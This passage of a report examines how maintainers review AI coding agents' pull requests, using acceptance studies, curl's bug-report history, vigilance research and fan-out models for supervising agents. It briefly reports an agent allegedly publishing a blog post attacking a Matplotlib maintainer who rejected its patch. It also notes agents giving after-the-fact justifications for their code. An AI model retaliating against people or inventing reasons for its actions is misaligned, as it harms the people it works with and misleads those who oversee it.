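In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) published AIDev, a dataset of 456,535 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub by June 2025. They compared 7,122 agent pull requests with 6,628 human ones, all from projects with at least 500 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). Agents have improved greatly since then, so these figures are a historical baseline.

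| Author | Accepted | Median hours to acceptance | Median hours to rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 3.9 | 27.6 |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Devin | 48.9% | 2.2 | 93.9 |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 17.2 | 4.6 |

In the AIDev dataset, projects accepted every agent's changes less often than people's, and usually rejected the bad ones within hours. The figures for Cursor and Claude Code are based on fewer than 150 pull requests each. Danjou's *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests* reports one maintainer's estimate that only one in ten AI-generated pull requests was legitimate. Every agent's acceptance rate in AIDev was much higher than that, but the two figures may describe different submitters. AIDev mixes patches from strangers with changes that a project's own developers asked their agents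 to write, so its acceptance rates do not show how good the strangers' patches were.

More recent data suggest that merge rates depend heavily on the repository. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers code that sets up servers and networks. Projects merged 78.9% of human pull requests and 87.4% of those with undisclosed agent involvement. Within the same repositories, however, the undisclosed agent changes were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged than human ones, after adjustment for size, tool and month. Agents had a higher overall merge rate only because much of their work went to projects that merge nearly everything.

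The same issue affects the review figures in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), which examined 33,596 agent pull requests from a later edition of AIDev, in repositories with at least 100 stars. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had comments only from AI reviewers, and a person visibly took part in the other 16%.

In projects with both agent and human pull requests in the sample, people checked the two at about the same rate. A person took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'. Subtracting these projects from the total leaves about 24,000 agent pull requests in repositories with no human ones in the sample. About 74% of those had no recorded review, and a person took part in only 10%. The low overall figure therefore comes largely from the kind of project in which people use agents.

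In the shared repositories, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI system, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% of human comments on people's pull requests. Someone who tells an agent to rerun the tests counts as taking part in the review, but may not have read the code.

### Are people merging their own agents' work?

A developer might give an agent a task, read the result and merge it without a comment. GitHub would record no review, even though no stranger was involved and she may have checked the change carefully. Some of the unreviewed changes must have been merged this way, but Duma and colleagues did not record who merged each pull request, or whether it was merged at all. Their 61% also includes submissions that nobody answered and silent approvals, which they could not tell apart from no review.

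Several indirect signs suggest that self-merging is common. In AIDev, half of the accepted Codex changes were merged within 18 minutes, which is fast for a volunteer who has to notice and understand a stranger's patch, but easy for someone waiting for their own agent to finish. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the submitter's attributes predicted merging better than any other group of factors, for both human and agent changes, and warns that independent oversight suffers when the same party writes and merges a change. The concentration of unreviewed agent work in particular repositories is also consistent with self-merging.

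None of these signs identifies who merged a given change. That requires records of who started and who approved each one. *Who Approved This?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) classifies 29,585 agent pull requests this way. Until such counts separate owners from strangers, the 61% is poor evidence that maintainers merge strangers' code unread. Outsiders usually cannot merge their own changes, so a stranger's unread patch is more likely to be waiting for review than to be part of the software.

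A merged change may still need work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same repositories. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of agents' changes would. The agent that made the original change wrote about 70% of these fixes, which saves people from writing them, but someone still has to check each one.

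### Ways to limit submissions

A project can accept submissions from everyone but set conditions for contributors. Carter reports that 35% of projects have a policy that permits AI-assisted contributions, 10% ban them, 23% plan a policy, and 32% neither have nor plan one. About three-quarters of existing policies require contributors to disclose AI use, and the same share make them responsible for reading and testing the code before they submit it. The Linux kernel project, for instance, asks contributors to disclose AI use in an "Assisted-by" line that names the tool and the model.

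Disclosure helps maintainers decide where to look first, but it doesn't reduce the number of submissions. It also relies on contributors' honesty, which may make their changes less likely to be merged. In the infrastructure study, pull requests that disclosed an agent were 10.4 percentage points less likely to be merged than human ones in the same repositories, compared with 4 points for undisclosed agents. The disclosed changes may have been worse, or reviewers may have been stricter once they knew. Either way, contributors who notice the pattern have a reason not to disclose, and Help Net Security reports that about one in five never mention AI. Policies may also add to review work. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research linking their adoption to more disclosure and longer exchanges between reviewers and authors.

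Bans penalize people who submit bad code, if the maintainer can identify them. Mitchell Hashimoto's terminal program Ghostty permanently bans people who submit bad AI-generated code and, according to Danjou, adds their names to a public list that other projects can use. This works best against people with a reputation to lose, and less well against someone who can open a new account in a minute or an agent running without supervision. Rejecting a submission can also provoke retaliation. After Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, rejected an agent's submission in February 2026, the agent allegedly published a blog post attacking him, Axios reported.

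The same month, GitHub began letting projects turn pull requests off entirely or accept them only from collaborators. In June 2026, according to the changelog date in *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026), it added a cap on how many pull requests a person without write access can have open at once. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) explains that projects can exempt contributors they trust. Because the cap applies to each person separately, it works well against one person whose agents submit fifty patches but does little to reduce the load when the same number come from fifty people.

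Some maintainers had already gone further. Steve Ruiz, the creator of the drawing software tldraw, began automatically closing every outside pull request. He asked why he should want other people's code when writing it had become the easy part. Outside patches had once saved him work, but he could now get similar code from his own agent, using his knowledge of the project to instruct it. Checking even a decent patch from a stranger can then take more work than the patch saves.

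### The case for refusing work

The programmer Armin Ronacher defends this kind of refusal in *The Final Bottleneck*, using two ideas from the design of busy computer systems. Backpressure makes senders slow down when the receiver falls behind, and load shedding drops requests that the system can't handle. When he wrote, the open-source AI agent OpenClaw had more than 2,500 open pull requests, and he compares making room for more to installing a bigger bathtub, which doesn't prevent an overflow. As an alternative, he points to the project Pi, which automatically closes pull requests from people who aren't yet trusted and sometimes pauses contributions.

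A maintainer who receives 30 changes a week and can review 10 will leave 20 unreviewed, whatever rule she adopts. If she keeps them all open, authors wait for months while their patches go stale, and she spends part of her reviewing time searching the backlog for something worth reading. If she immediately closes the 20 she can't review, she can still review the other 10, and the authors of the closed changes know not to wait.

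Choosing which 20 to close is difficult. Sorting by quality would take up reviewing time, so projects sort pull requests by who submitted them instead. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) notes that acceptance already depended partly on a contributor's standing and earlier dealings with a project. Automatic closing makes reputation a requirement, so newcomers must be trusted before anyone will read their work, even though they need accepted work to earn that trust.

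Newcomers lose this route just as more of them are able to take it. In the Linux Foundation's survey, 71% of contributors said AI had made them more willing to join projects with unfamiliar languages or code. Newcomers also lose the comments on a first patch, which have taught many programmers what a project expects. A project that turns away strangers for long enough will have fewer experienced people to become maintainers, so a measure that protects review capacity this year may reduce it in five years.

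Less drastic limits preserve some of this. A low cap on submissions still lets a newcomer submit one careful change, and a project can ask for a short discussion of the problem before it accepts any code. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* describes another option, the "prompt request", in which an outsider submits instructions for an agent instead of finished code. Maintainers can judge a paragraph of instructions faster than a patch, and if they like the idea, they can run the instructions with their own agent. They still have to review the resulting code, but only for ideas they have chosen to pursue.

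### How curl's problem changed

The experience of curl, a widely used program and code library for transferring data over the internet, suggests that slop is only part of the problem. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders who reported genuine security flaws. They submitted written reports rather than pull requests, but a maintainer still had to investigate each one, and a false report could look as convincing as a real one.

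TechRadar's *Open source software users are being hit by AI-written junk bug reports* recorded that by late 2024 Stenberg was complaining that AI slop arrived "regularly and at volume". He counted two such reports in 2023, six in 2024 and 37 in 2025, according to LeadDev, and at one point he wrote that curl had never received a valid security report made with AI's help. Even 37 reports, a small number compared with the queues on GitHub, were a burden because few people could assess a claimed flaw in curl, and they could not safely ignore one.

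According to Danjou, the share of reports that described real flaws fell below 5%, so the team investigated more than 20 for each one, and at one point seven reports arrived within sixteen hours. Stenberg wrote of a "serious mental toll". In January 2026 he closed the bounty, which had paid out more than $100,000 over seven years.

By April 2026, about three months later, Stenberg said that curl had "stopped getting AI slop security reports", according to Help Net Security. Instead, it was receiving a growing number of very good reports, almost all made with the help of AI.

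The end of the payments probably explains part of the change. It removed most of the private gain from sending a speculative report, which is the remedy implied by the commons argument. But withdrawing a reward doesn't make the remaining reports good, so better AI systems, or more skilled people using them, must also have contributed. The two changes came too close together to measure their effects separately. Geerling had argued in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, based on his experience with more than 300 projects, that AI slop was getting easier to produce but no smarter. Experience at curl soon contradicted him, at least for security reports.

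Better reports do not necessarily mean less work. A maintainer can close a false report once she has assessed it, but a true one also needs a fix, a test and a public notice. The total time is roughly

hours = reports × (hours to assess one + share valid × hours to fix one)

Poor submissions can overload maintainers by wasting their time. A large volume of good submissions can also overload them, even though the work is worth doing. In a hypothetical case, 20 reports arrive, each takes an hour to assess, and each genuine flaw takes ten more hours to deal with. The total is 30 hours if 5% of the reports are valid and 140 hours if 60% are.

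False reports and an excess of good ones also call for different remedies. A project can discourage false reports by removing the reward, and nobody loses anything useful. Ronacher recommends refusing excess pull requests, but a project cannot do the same with good security reports, because each flaw stays in the software, open to attackers, whether or not a volunteer has time to read the report. Stricter filtering would therefore not help with an excess of good reports, though more people with the time and knowledge to fix the flaws would.

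## Why reviewing machine-written code is tiring and error-prone

Adding reviewers helps only to the extent that they find the faults in the code they read. People miss more faults when they are tired or hurried, when faults are rare, and when they trust the source of the work. Psychologists measured several of these effects in radar watching and baggage screening long before coding agents existed, and a few recent experiments have tested programmers.

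### The four steps of a review

To review the postcode fix from the online shop, a reviewer first works out its intent, which is to make the checkout page accept valid Northern Irish postcodes. She then builds a mental model of the change: what the code did before, what it does now, and which other parts of the shop depend on it. The program that prints delivery labels might use the same function. She uses the model to look for faults, imagining inputs that would break the code, such as seven random characters. Finally, she decides whether she has enough evidence to approve the change.

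A reviewer spends much of her effort understanding a change before she can find faults in it. A human author has already worked out what the change is for and how it works while writing it, and can often explain both in a two-minute conversation. *Plausible Is Not Enough* cites earlier research in which missing information about a change confused reviewers and delayed their work. With AI-written code, developers spend much of their mental effort understanding and validating the code rather than generating it, according to the studies that *Beyond Productivity* (2026) reviews.

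A reviewer in a hurry can skip building the mental model and just compare the changed lines with the summary. In the postcode case, she would confirm the changes the summary described and miss the loosened rule.

### What differs when an agent wrote the code

Agents tend to write more code than the task needs. In *Position*, Wang, Yang and colleagues found that agents' successful solutions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with known fixes, were consistently longer than the reference solutions. Surplus code takes time to read even when it is harmless. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites a finding that 9.9% of the methods (named blocks of code) that agents wrote were removed during review. Reviewers had to read those methods before deciding that the project didn't need them.

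When a colleague is unsure of some code, a clumsy name or a missing test often shows the reviewer where to slow down. An agent's code may lack these signs, because it can be tidy and come with a confident summary even where the logic is wrong.

Passing tests offer only limited reassurance. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers review patches without knowing who wrote them. According to LeadDev, they would have rejected between half and two-thirds of the AI-written patches that had passed the automated tests, depending on the model. They approved only 68% of human patches already known to be good, so they would have rejected some of the AI-written patches even if humans had written them. The results date from March 2026 and do not cover newer models. Tests that an agent writes along with the code are weaker evidence still. Wang and colleagues point out that these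 tests are no longer independent of the code, and that the reviewer must make sure they check the intended behaviour.

Often nobody can explain the agent's choices either. One game developer interviewed for *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) said they would assume a person had some reason for writing strangely complex code, but would find the same code from an AI suspicious. A reviewer can ask the agent for its reasons, but it may give a new justification that had no part in the original choice. In the survey of 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 29.3% named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written pull request, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one.

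### When the submitter has not read it either

The contributor who submits an agent's change could fill this gap by studying the code first. In *The agent principal-agent problem* (2026), the programmer David Crawshaw argues that contributors have little reason to do so. The title refers to a problem in economics, in which a principal depends on the work of an agent whose effort is hard to observe. Here the principal is the reviewer, and the agent is the human contributor, not the AI. Reviewers used to be able to judge a contributor's effort easily by reading the code. AI-written code looks much the same whether the contributor spent a day on the problem or typed two sentences, so reviewers can no longer judge effort this way.

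Crawshaw writes that, at best, the contributor reads and corrects the AI's code before a colleague reviews it again, which doubles the amount of review. In practice, he sees contributors try the program for a few minutes, submit the change, and paste the reviewer's comments back into the AI system without reading them. The reviewer is then directing someone else's coding agent through a person who adds nothing.

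Crawshaw says nobody follows the more careful process, although most contributors in the Linux Foundation's survey said they did. His point about incentives doesn't depend on how many do, because a reviewer can't tell from a tidy change whether its contributor followed the process.

Crawshaw's own team of nine has dropped the second reader. The person who instructs the agent also reads the code, releases it and takes responsibility for the result, and the team has invested heavily in automated tests to reduce the risk. Crawshaw calls his evidence anecdotal and does not think the arrangement would work in large companies, where people trust each other less. Dropping the second reader also removes one way that knowledge spreads through the team.

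He is willing to lose the second reader partly because he thinks ordinary review "will not catch your bugs". Khojah and colleagues cite research that only partly supports this view. It found that about 15% of the changes prompted by review address how the program behaves, including serious defects, and the rest improve structure or documentation.

### Twice the changes, five times the escapes

The number of faults that get past review depends on three quantities:

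escaped faults = changes × share faulty × (1 − share caught)

Suppose a team receives 20 changes a day, 10% of them are faulty, and its reviewers catch 80% of the faulty ones. On average, 0.4 faulty changes get through review each day, or two per five-day week. If agents then double the number of changes and the fault rate stays the same, four faulty changes arrive each day. If the reviewers, who have no more time than before, catch only half of those, two get through every day.

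| | Changes a day | Share faulty | Share caught | Escapes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 20 | 10% | 80% | 0.4 |
| Double volume, same care | 40 | 10% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Double volume, less care | 40 | 10% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Double volume, less care, better agents | 40 | 2% | 50% | 0.4 |

Doubling the volume of changes lets five times as many faulty ones through review, because the share that reviewers miss also rises, from 20% to 50%. These numbers are invented, but for any team, the number of faulty changes that get through is the number submitted multiplied by the share missed. To get back to 0.4 a day without better agents, the reviewers would have to catch 90% of the faulty changes, compared with the 80% they caught when they had half as many changes to read.

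Agents keep improving, but this may help less than the last row shows. The figures in that row are right only if reviewers still catch half of the faults when only one change in fifty is faulty, and experiments on visual search suggest that they might catch fewer.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers are also susceptible to it.

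In 1,000 images, these rates give 35 missed targets out of 500 in the first condition and 3 out of 10 in the second. Making targets 50 times rarer reduced misses only about 12-fold. If code review works the same way, a better agent still reduces the number of faults that escape review, but by less than its lower error rate would suggest. A team that responded by merging twelve times as many changes would let through about as many faults as before.

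Researchers have proposed several explanations for why people miss rare targets. People who rarely see a target may get used to answering "nothing here" and give that answer sooner, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches with 10% and 50% target prevalence among 60 people and concluded that mind wandering is the main cause of these misses (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

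The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven changes to the task that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Neither forcing people to answer more slowly nor having two people search together helped. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but they also led people to report more targets that weren't there. If this holds for code, more time or a second approver will do little to help reviewers who expect to find nothing wrong.

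In code review, as in baggage screening, the material stays in view until the person moves on. But a screener knows roughly what a knife looks like, while a fault in code may be a missing line or a wrong assumption, and finding it takes reasoning as well as looking. Reviewers also find small things to comment on in many changes whose logic is sound, which might keep them alert or might use up the attention they need for the rare serious fault. An experiment that varied the share of faulty pull requests would show how strong the effect is among programmers.

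### Long sessions and the vigilance decrement

Before the low-prevalence experiments, which varied the share of targets, researchers had studied how people's performance on an unchanging task changed over time. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand and report rare irregularities in its movement. They noticed fewer irregularities as the session went on, a decline known as the vigilance decrement.

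Mackworth's sessions lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive that long without mistakes. People also respond more slowly as they tire. *The vigilance decrement* describes one later experiment in which reaction times grew longer over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes and improved after an interruption at 40 minutes.

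These results transfer less directly to code review than the baggage experiments do. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments vanish after a moment, whereas a screening image remains until the expert is finished. A code reviewer whose mind wanders can likewise reread the lines. The clock test is closer to watching an agent's actions scroll past in real time. It is reasonable to expect reviewers to get worse during a long session and breaks to help, but Mackworth's work does not provide a maximum number of minutes or lines for a code review.

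### Failing to see a fault and hesitating to object

A fall in the share of faults caught can mean that reviewers have become worse at telling faulty changes from sound ones. It can also mean that they have become more reluctant to object. *Beyond detection rate* argues that vigilance research often confuses the two because it looks only at detections. Signal detection theory separates them by also counting false alarms, which in code review are objections to sound changes. It measures the ability to discriminate with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"):

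d′ = z(share of faulty changes questioned) − z(share of sound changes questioned)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A reviewer who questions faulty and sound changes equally often has a d′ of zero.

| | Faulty changes questioned | Sound changes questioned | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
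| Less able to tell them apart | 50% | 20% | 0.84 |
| More reluctant to object | 50% | 5% | 1.64 |

In the lower two rows, the reviewer catches half of the faulty changes, as in the example of the overloaded team. In the middle row, her judgement has deteriorated. In the bottom row, it is nearly as good as before, but she needs stronger evidence before she flags a change. Even a rested reviewer with plenty of time can fall into this habit.

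*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses misses of rare targets as a shift in how willing people are to report a doubtful case. The shift is partly reasonable. If 10% of changes are faulty, a reviewer who questions 80% of faulty changes and 20% of sound ones makes about two needless objections for every fault she finds. If only 1% are faulty, she makes about 25. Authors will complain, and she will probably start to let doubtful cases pass. Whether she should depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. Finding one fault is worth 25 needless objections on a payment system, but not on an internal report page.

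### Do reviewers trust AI-written code too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on it in 2010 and concluded that it affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Much of that research concerned pilots and operators who used automated decision aids, such as warning systems. Unlike these users, programmers can usually inspect how the machine's answer works, if they take the time.

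In an early experiment with a similar result, Perry and colleagues gave 47 programmers security-related tasks. *Plausible Is Not Enough* reports that those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. But they were writing the code, so they may have felt responsible for it in a way a reviewer would not.

Khojah and colleagues asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file, while a camera tracked their eyes. Human programmers had written the code before ChatGPT's release, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. Each passage was labelled for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code itself could not explain the results.

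Participants spent longer on passages with the AI label. They spent 15 seconds (60%) longer on a complex 25-line passage, but the difference was negligible on very short ones. Many said they had also read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements did not support this. The average jump between points, which is shorter when someone reads closely, was the same with and without the label.

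The extra time may not have improved the reviews. The researchers planted faults in every file but did not record whether participants found them. Some of the extra time may have come from the label, which included the instruction supposedly given to the AI. Fourteen participants used this instruction in their review, and some repeatedly compared it with the code.

A larger experiment, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh and colleagues, 2026), did measure whether people made the right decision. Its 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed revision, which was correct in some cases and wrong in others. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether a label named a human or an AI as the source. People accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, alone or in combination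 with complexity.

Participants who saw the AI label did not accept more wrong revisions, which suggests that programmers don't have a strong bias towards accepting AI output. In the survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 64.9% of practitioners said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human ones. If some uncertainty remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. These are self-reports, and the eye-tracking study shows how far people's accounts of their own reviewing can differ from what they do.

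The experiments also lasted about an hour, while trust in a tool grows over months of mostly good results. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice. One participant recalled checking facts "a lot more cautiously" six months earlier, while others said the burden of checking had grown. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that people may similarly stop noticing a label that nearly every change carries. At the company He and colleagues studied, most changes carried a label.

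Trust can also narrow a reviewer's search even when she doesn't accept everything. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with and without an automatically generated review to start from. According to the summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the AI's review redirected their attention and led them to report more minor issues, but they found no more serious ones, saved no time and felt no more confident. AI systems have improved a lot since 2024, so the quality of those comments is out of date. The effect on attention may persist, though, because better comments give a reviewer more reason to look only where they point.

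### Bainbridge's ironies

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make the human part of it harder. The machine takes over the routine work, and people keep the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. They also have to watch the machine and step in when it fails, with less practice than before because they had kept up their skills by doing the routine work.

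In *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen applies Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents. Agents often write a plan for a person to approve before they act, and he notes that these plans commonly run to more than 50 or 100 lines in a uniformly confident tone. Most plans are fine, but in his example there is a mistake somewhere after line 123. Bainbridge had recommended artificial help for noticing rare events, with "alarms on alarms" if necessary, and Friedrichsen observes that a wall of text gives the reader no such help.

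Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants, where an operator may have seconds to prevent an accident. Friedrichsen concedes that most office work has no such deadline, but argues that companies create one when they expect people to approve work as fast as agents produce it. The comparison is an analogy, and neither author measured code reviewers. The argument about skills is probably the most relevant to software. A reviewer who has stopped writing code will find it harder to build the mental model that a difficult change requires, and as agents improve, a larger share of the remaining faults will be difficult. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people, which is a problem for a company that bought agents to save money.

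### Fatigue, haste and misplaced trust

When reviewers start to miss faults, their team needs to know why, because a remedy for one cause can be useless against another. If the cause is fatigue, reviewers should miss more faults later in a session, even when they spend as long on the last change as on the first. Breaks and shorter sessions are the obvious remedy, and the reaction-time experiment gives some support for them.

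Lack of time affects rested people too. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) cites research that found developers tend to avoid the effort of understanding code when finishing the task is the priority. If time is the constraint, reviewers should catch a larger share of faults when they have more minutes per change, and that share should be as low in the morning as in the late afternoon. Breaks would make the shortage worse because changes keep arriving while reviewers rest. The team has to take in fewer changes or find more hours for review. The result of Singh and colleagues suggests giving the extra time to complex changes first.

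AI tools do not seem to save developers time on reviewing. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, developers reported spending less time than before on every development task the survey asked about except reviewing.

Misplaced trust is harder to detect because the reviewer feels fine and the queue is short. She may have half an hour to review a change but approve it after five minutes because the agent's last forty changes caused no trouble. She needs evidence that does not come from the agent, such as tests written by somebody else, and she needs to find out when she has missed something. More rest or review time will not solve the problem. In the same survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 55.2% of practitioners said that working through the critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, while 28.5% said the same of a human-written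 one. Working through these cases is a good defence against misplaced trust, but a hurried reviewer does not have time to do it.

Most teams cannot use their existing records to tell these causes apart. They know which faults were found after a merge but not how many remain in the code, so they cannot calculate the share that reviewers catch unless someone plants known faults. They can log the time of day, the minutes spent and the number of objections for each review. If objections become rarer while the time per change stays the same, the code may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking for faults. Carefully rereading a few approved changes would help to show which.

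## Notifications and approval requests from many agents at once

Much of the checking that agents require happens before there is a pull request to review. The developer running the agents has to answer their questions while they work, and each question interrupts something else, often her answer to another agent.

### A morning with three agents

Suppose the developer at the online shop starts three agents at nine o'clock. One fixes the postcode fault, one builds a gift-card feature, and one searches old code for security holes. At 9:04 the postcode agent asks for permission to install a testing package. While she reads the request, the gift-card agent reports that it has no password for the payment provider's test system. At 9:11 the security agent posts a list of 14 possible holes and keeps searching. At 9:15 the postcode agent opens its pull request, and by then she has forgotten what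 the gift-card agent needed.

A permission request or a missing password blocks an agent until the reviewer responds. A list of gaps is only for information, so the reviewer can read it later without holding up any agent. If everything arrives as the same kind of pop-up, the reviewer has to open each one to find out which agents are blocked.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists common reasons Claude Code stops, based on 500,000 completed turns that Claude classified for the company. In 35% of cases, the agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches. It stopped to get diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to request missing passwords or access in 12%, and to get approval in 11%. Broader permissions would therefore remove only a small part of these stops, because most occur when the agent needs a decision or information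 it lacks. The prompts that appear before individual commands are probably additional to these stops.

In Stack Overflow's *Coding agents are giving everyone decision fatigue*, Pratima Arora, an executive at the software vendor Smartsheet, said that working hours had stayed the same while the number of decisions in a day had grown. Her company sells automation, but her description fits the example, in which the developer makes four decisions about three subjects in 15 minutes and writes no code.

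### How many agents can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers worked on this problem two decades ago, when they wanted one person to control several robots. They called the number that a person can handle at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, put it in this form:

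fan-out = (time unattended ÷ attention time per stop) + 1

The time unattended is how long a robot can be expected to run before its performance drops below an acceptable level. The attention time is how long a person needs to bring it back to its best performance. Dividing the time unattended by the attention time gives the number of other robots the person can serve while one runs alone, and adding 1 counts that robot too.

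If a coding agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of a developer's attention, the fan-out, or number of agents she can keep running, is 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5. Each agent takes 5 minutes in every 25, so five agents take up all her time. But after dealing with four other agents, she may no longer remember what this one was doing. If she needs 3 minutes to regain the context, each stop takes 8 minutes and the fan-out falls to 20 ÷ 8 + 1 = 3.5. She can then run three agents without delay, but a fourth would regularly have to wait.

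| Minutes unattended | Minutes of attention per stop | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 40 | 8 | 6 |
| 20 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1.15 |

Doubling the time agents run between stops increases the number a person can supervise by exactly as much as halving the time the person spends on each stop. The bottom row uses 45 seconds, the median length of a Claude Code turn in Anthropic's data from the winter of 2025–26. If an agent stops after 45 seconds and then needs five minutes of attention, the person has no time for a second agent. The longest 0.1% of turns ran for over 45 minutes, so the number of agents a person can supervise depends heavily on the task.

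Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* with simulated robots that searched mazes. Eight people at a time competed for cash prizes, each with 18 robots. Each person kept an average of 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a way round. When the researchers kept the planning robots the same but lowered the screen resolution, so that people had to scroll to see the whole maze, the average fell to 4.0.

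Their results also show where the formula is too simple. With one type of robot, slowing the robots down let people handle 4.4 at once instead of 1.6, but the estimated effort per interaction rose by about 39%. Olsen and Wood attribute such increases to the work of monitoring more robots and switching between them. They calculated the effort from the fan-out, so this is indirect evidence. If the same is true of coding agents, each stop takes more attention time as agents are added, and the formula overestimates how many agents one person can handle in large teams. Olsen and Goodrich thought regaining context was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became.

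### When several agents stop together

Crandall and colleagues presented the formula as an upper limit for identical, independent robots. It also requires that the robots stop one after another without overlap and that the person does nothing else. Real agents stop at irregular times. Suppose the working and handling times vary randomly around averages of 20 and 5 minutes, with the exponential distribution used earlier for the review queue. With five agents, each stopped agent waits about six minutes before the developer gets to it. On average, 3.2 agents are working, compared with the four that the formula implies. The developer is also idle for a fifth of the time because the stops come in clusters. With three agents, 2.2 would be working on average, each would wait about two minutes per stop, and she would have almost half her time free for other work.

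Coding agents on the same project are rarely independent. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Google engineer Boonstra (2026) describes a colleague renaming something in a shared file while an agent still works from yesterday's copy. The agent then writes code that calls a function that no longer exists. If five agents use the old copy, all five may need correcting at about the same time.

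An agent can also be busy without making progress. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that moves quickly towards its target and into a dead end. Similarly, a coding agent may work on the wrong design for 20 minutes without stopping, so the time until it stops can overstate how long it can safely be left alone.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting times to a simulation of one operator with several drones. The predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%. The main source of delay was operators losing track of the situation. The prediction still fell by 36% when the drones were highly automated and the operator handled only exceptions, so better automation alone did not remove the problem. If the same reductions applied to the example with a fan-out of 5, the developer could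 supervise between 1.7 and 3.2 agents. Supervising drones in flight is different from supervising coding agents, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

### How approval fatigue develops

A developer who is new to an agent usually has reason to read its permission requests, because she does not yet know what it will do, and some commands can delete files or send data elsewhere. But its first requests might be to run the tests, list a folder and install a package, all of which are harmless in this case. Reading each one carefully takes her a few seconds and interrupts her concentration without preventing any harm.

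Soon she can predict her answer before she reads the question. She starts to look only at the first word of each command, and later only at the position of the button. When a command that would delete the wrong folder arrives in the same format as the previous 60, she approves it. Boonstra saw developers on her own team click "Approve" reflexively when faced with a constant stream of small requests.

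Reading requests less carefully can be sensible when few of them are dangerous. If the developer gets 100 requests a day, needs ten seconds to read each one properly, and one in 1,000 is dangerous, she has to read for almost three hours, spread over ten working days, to catch it. That effort is worthwhile if the command would erase a customer database but not if it would erase a scratch file, and the prompts usually look alike in both cases.

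Some users turn off approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

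### What acceptance rates show

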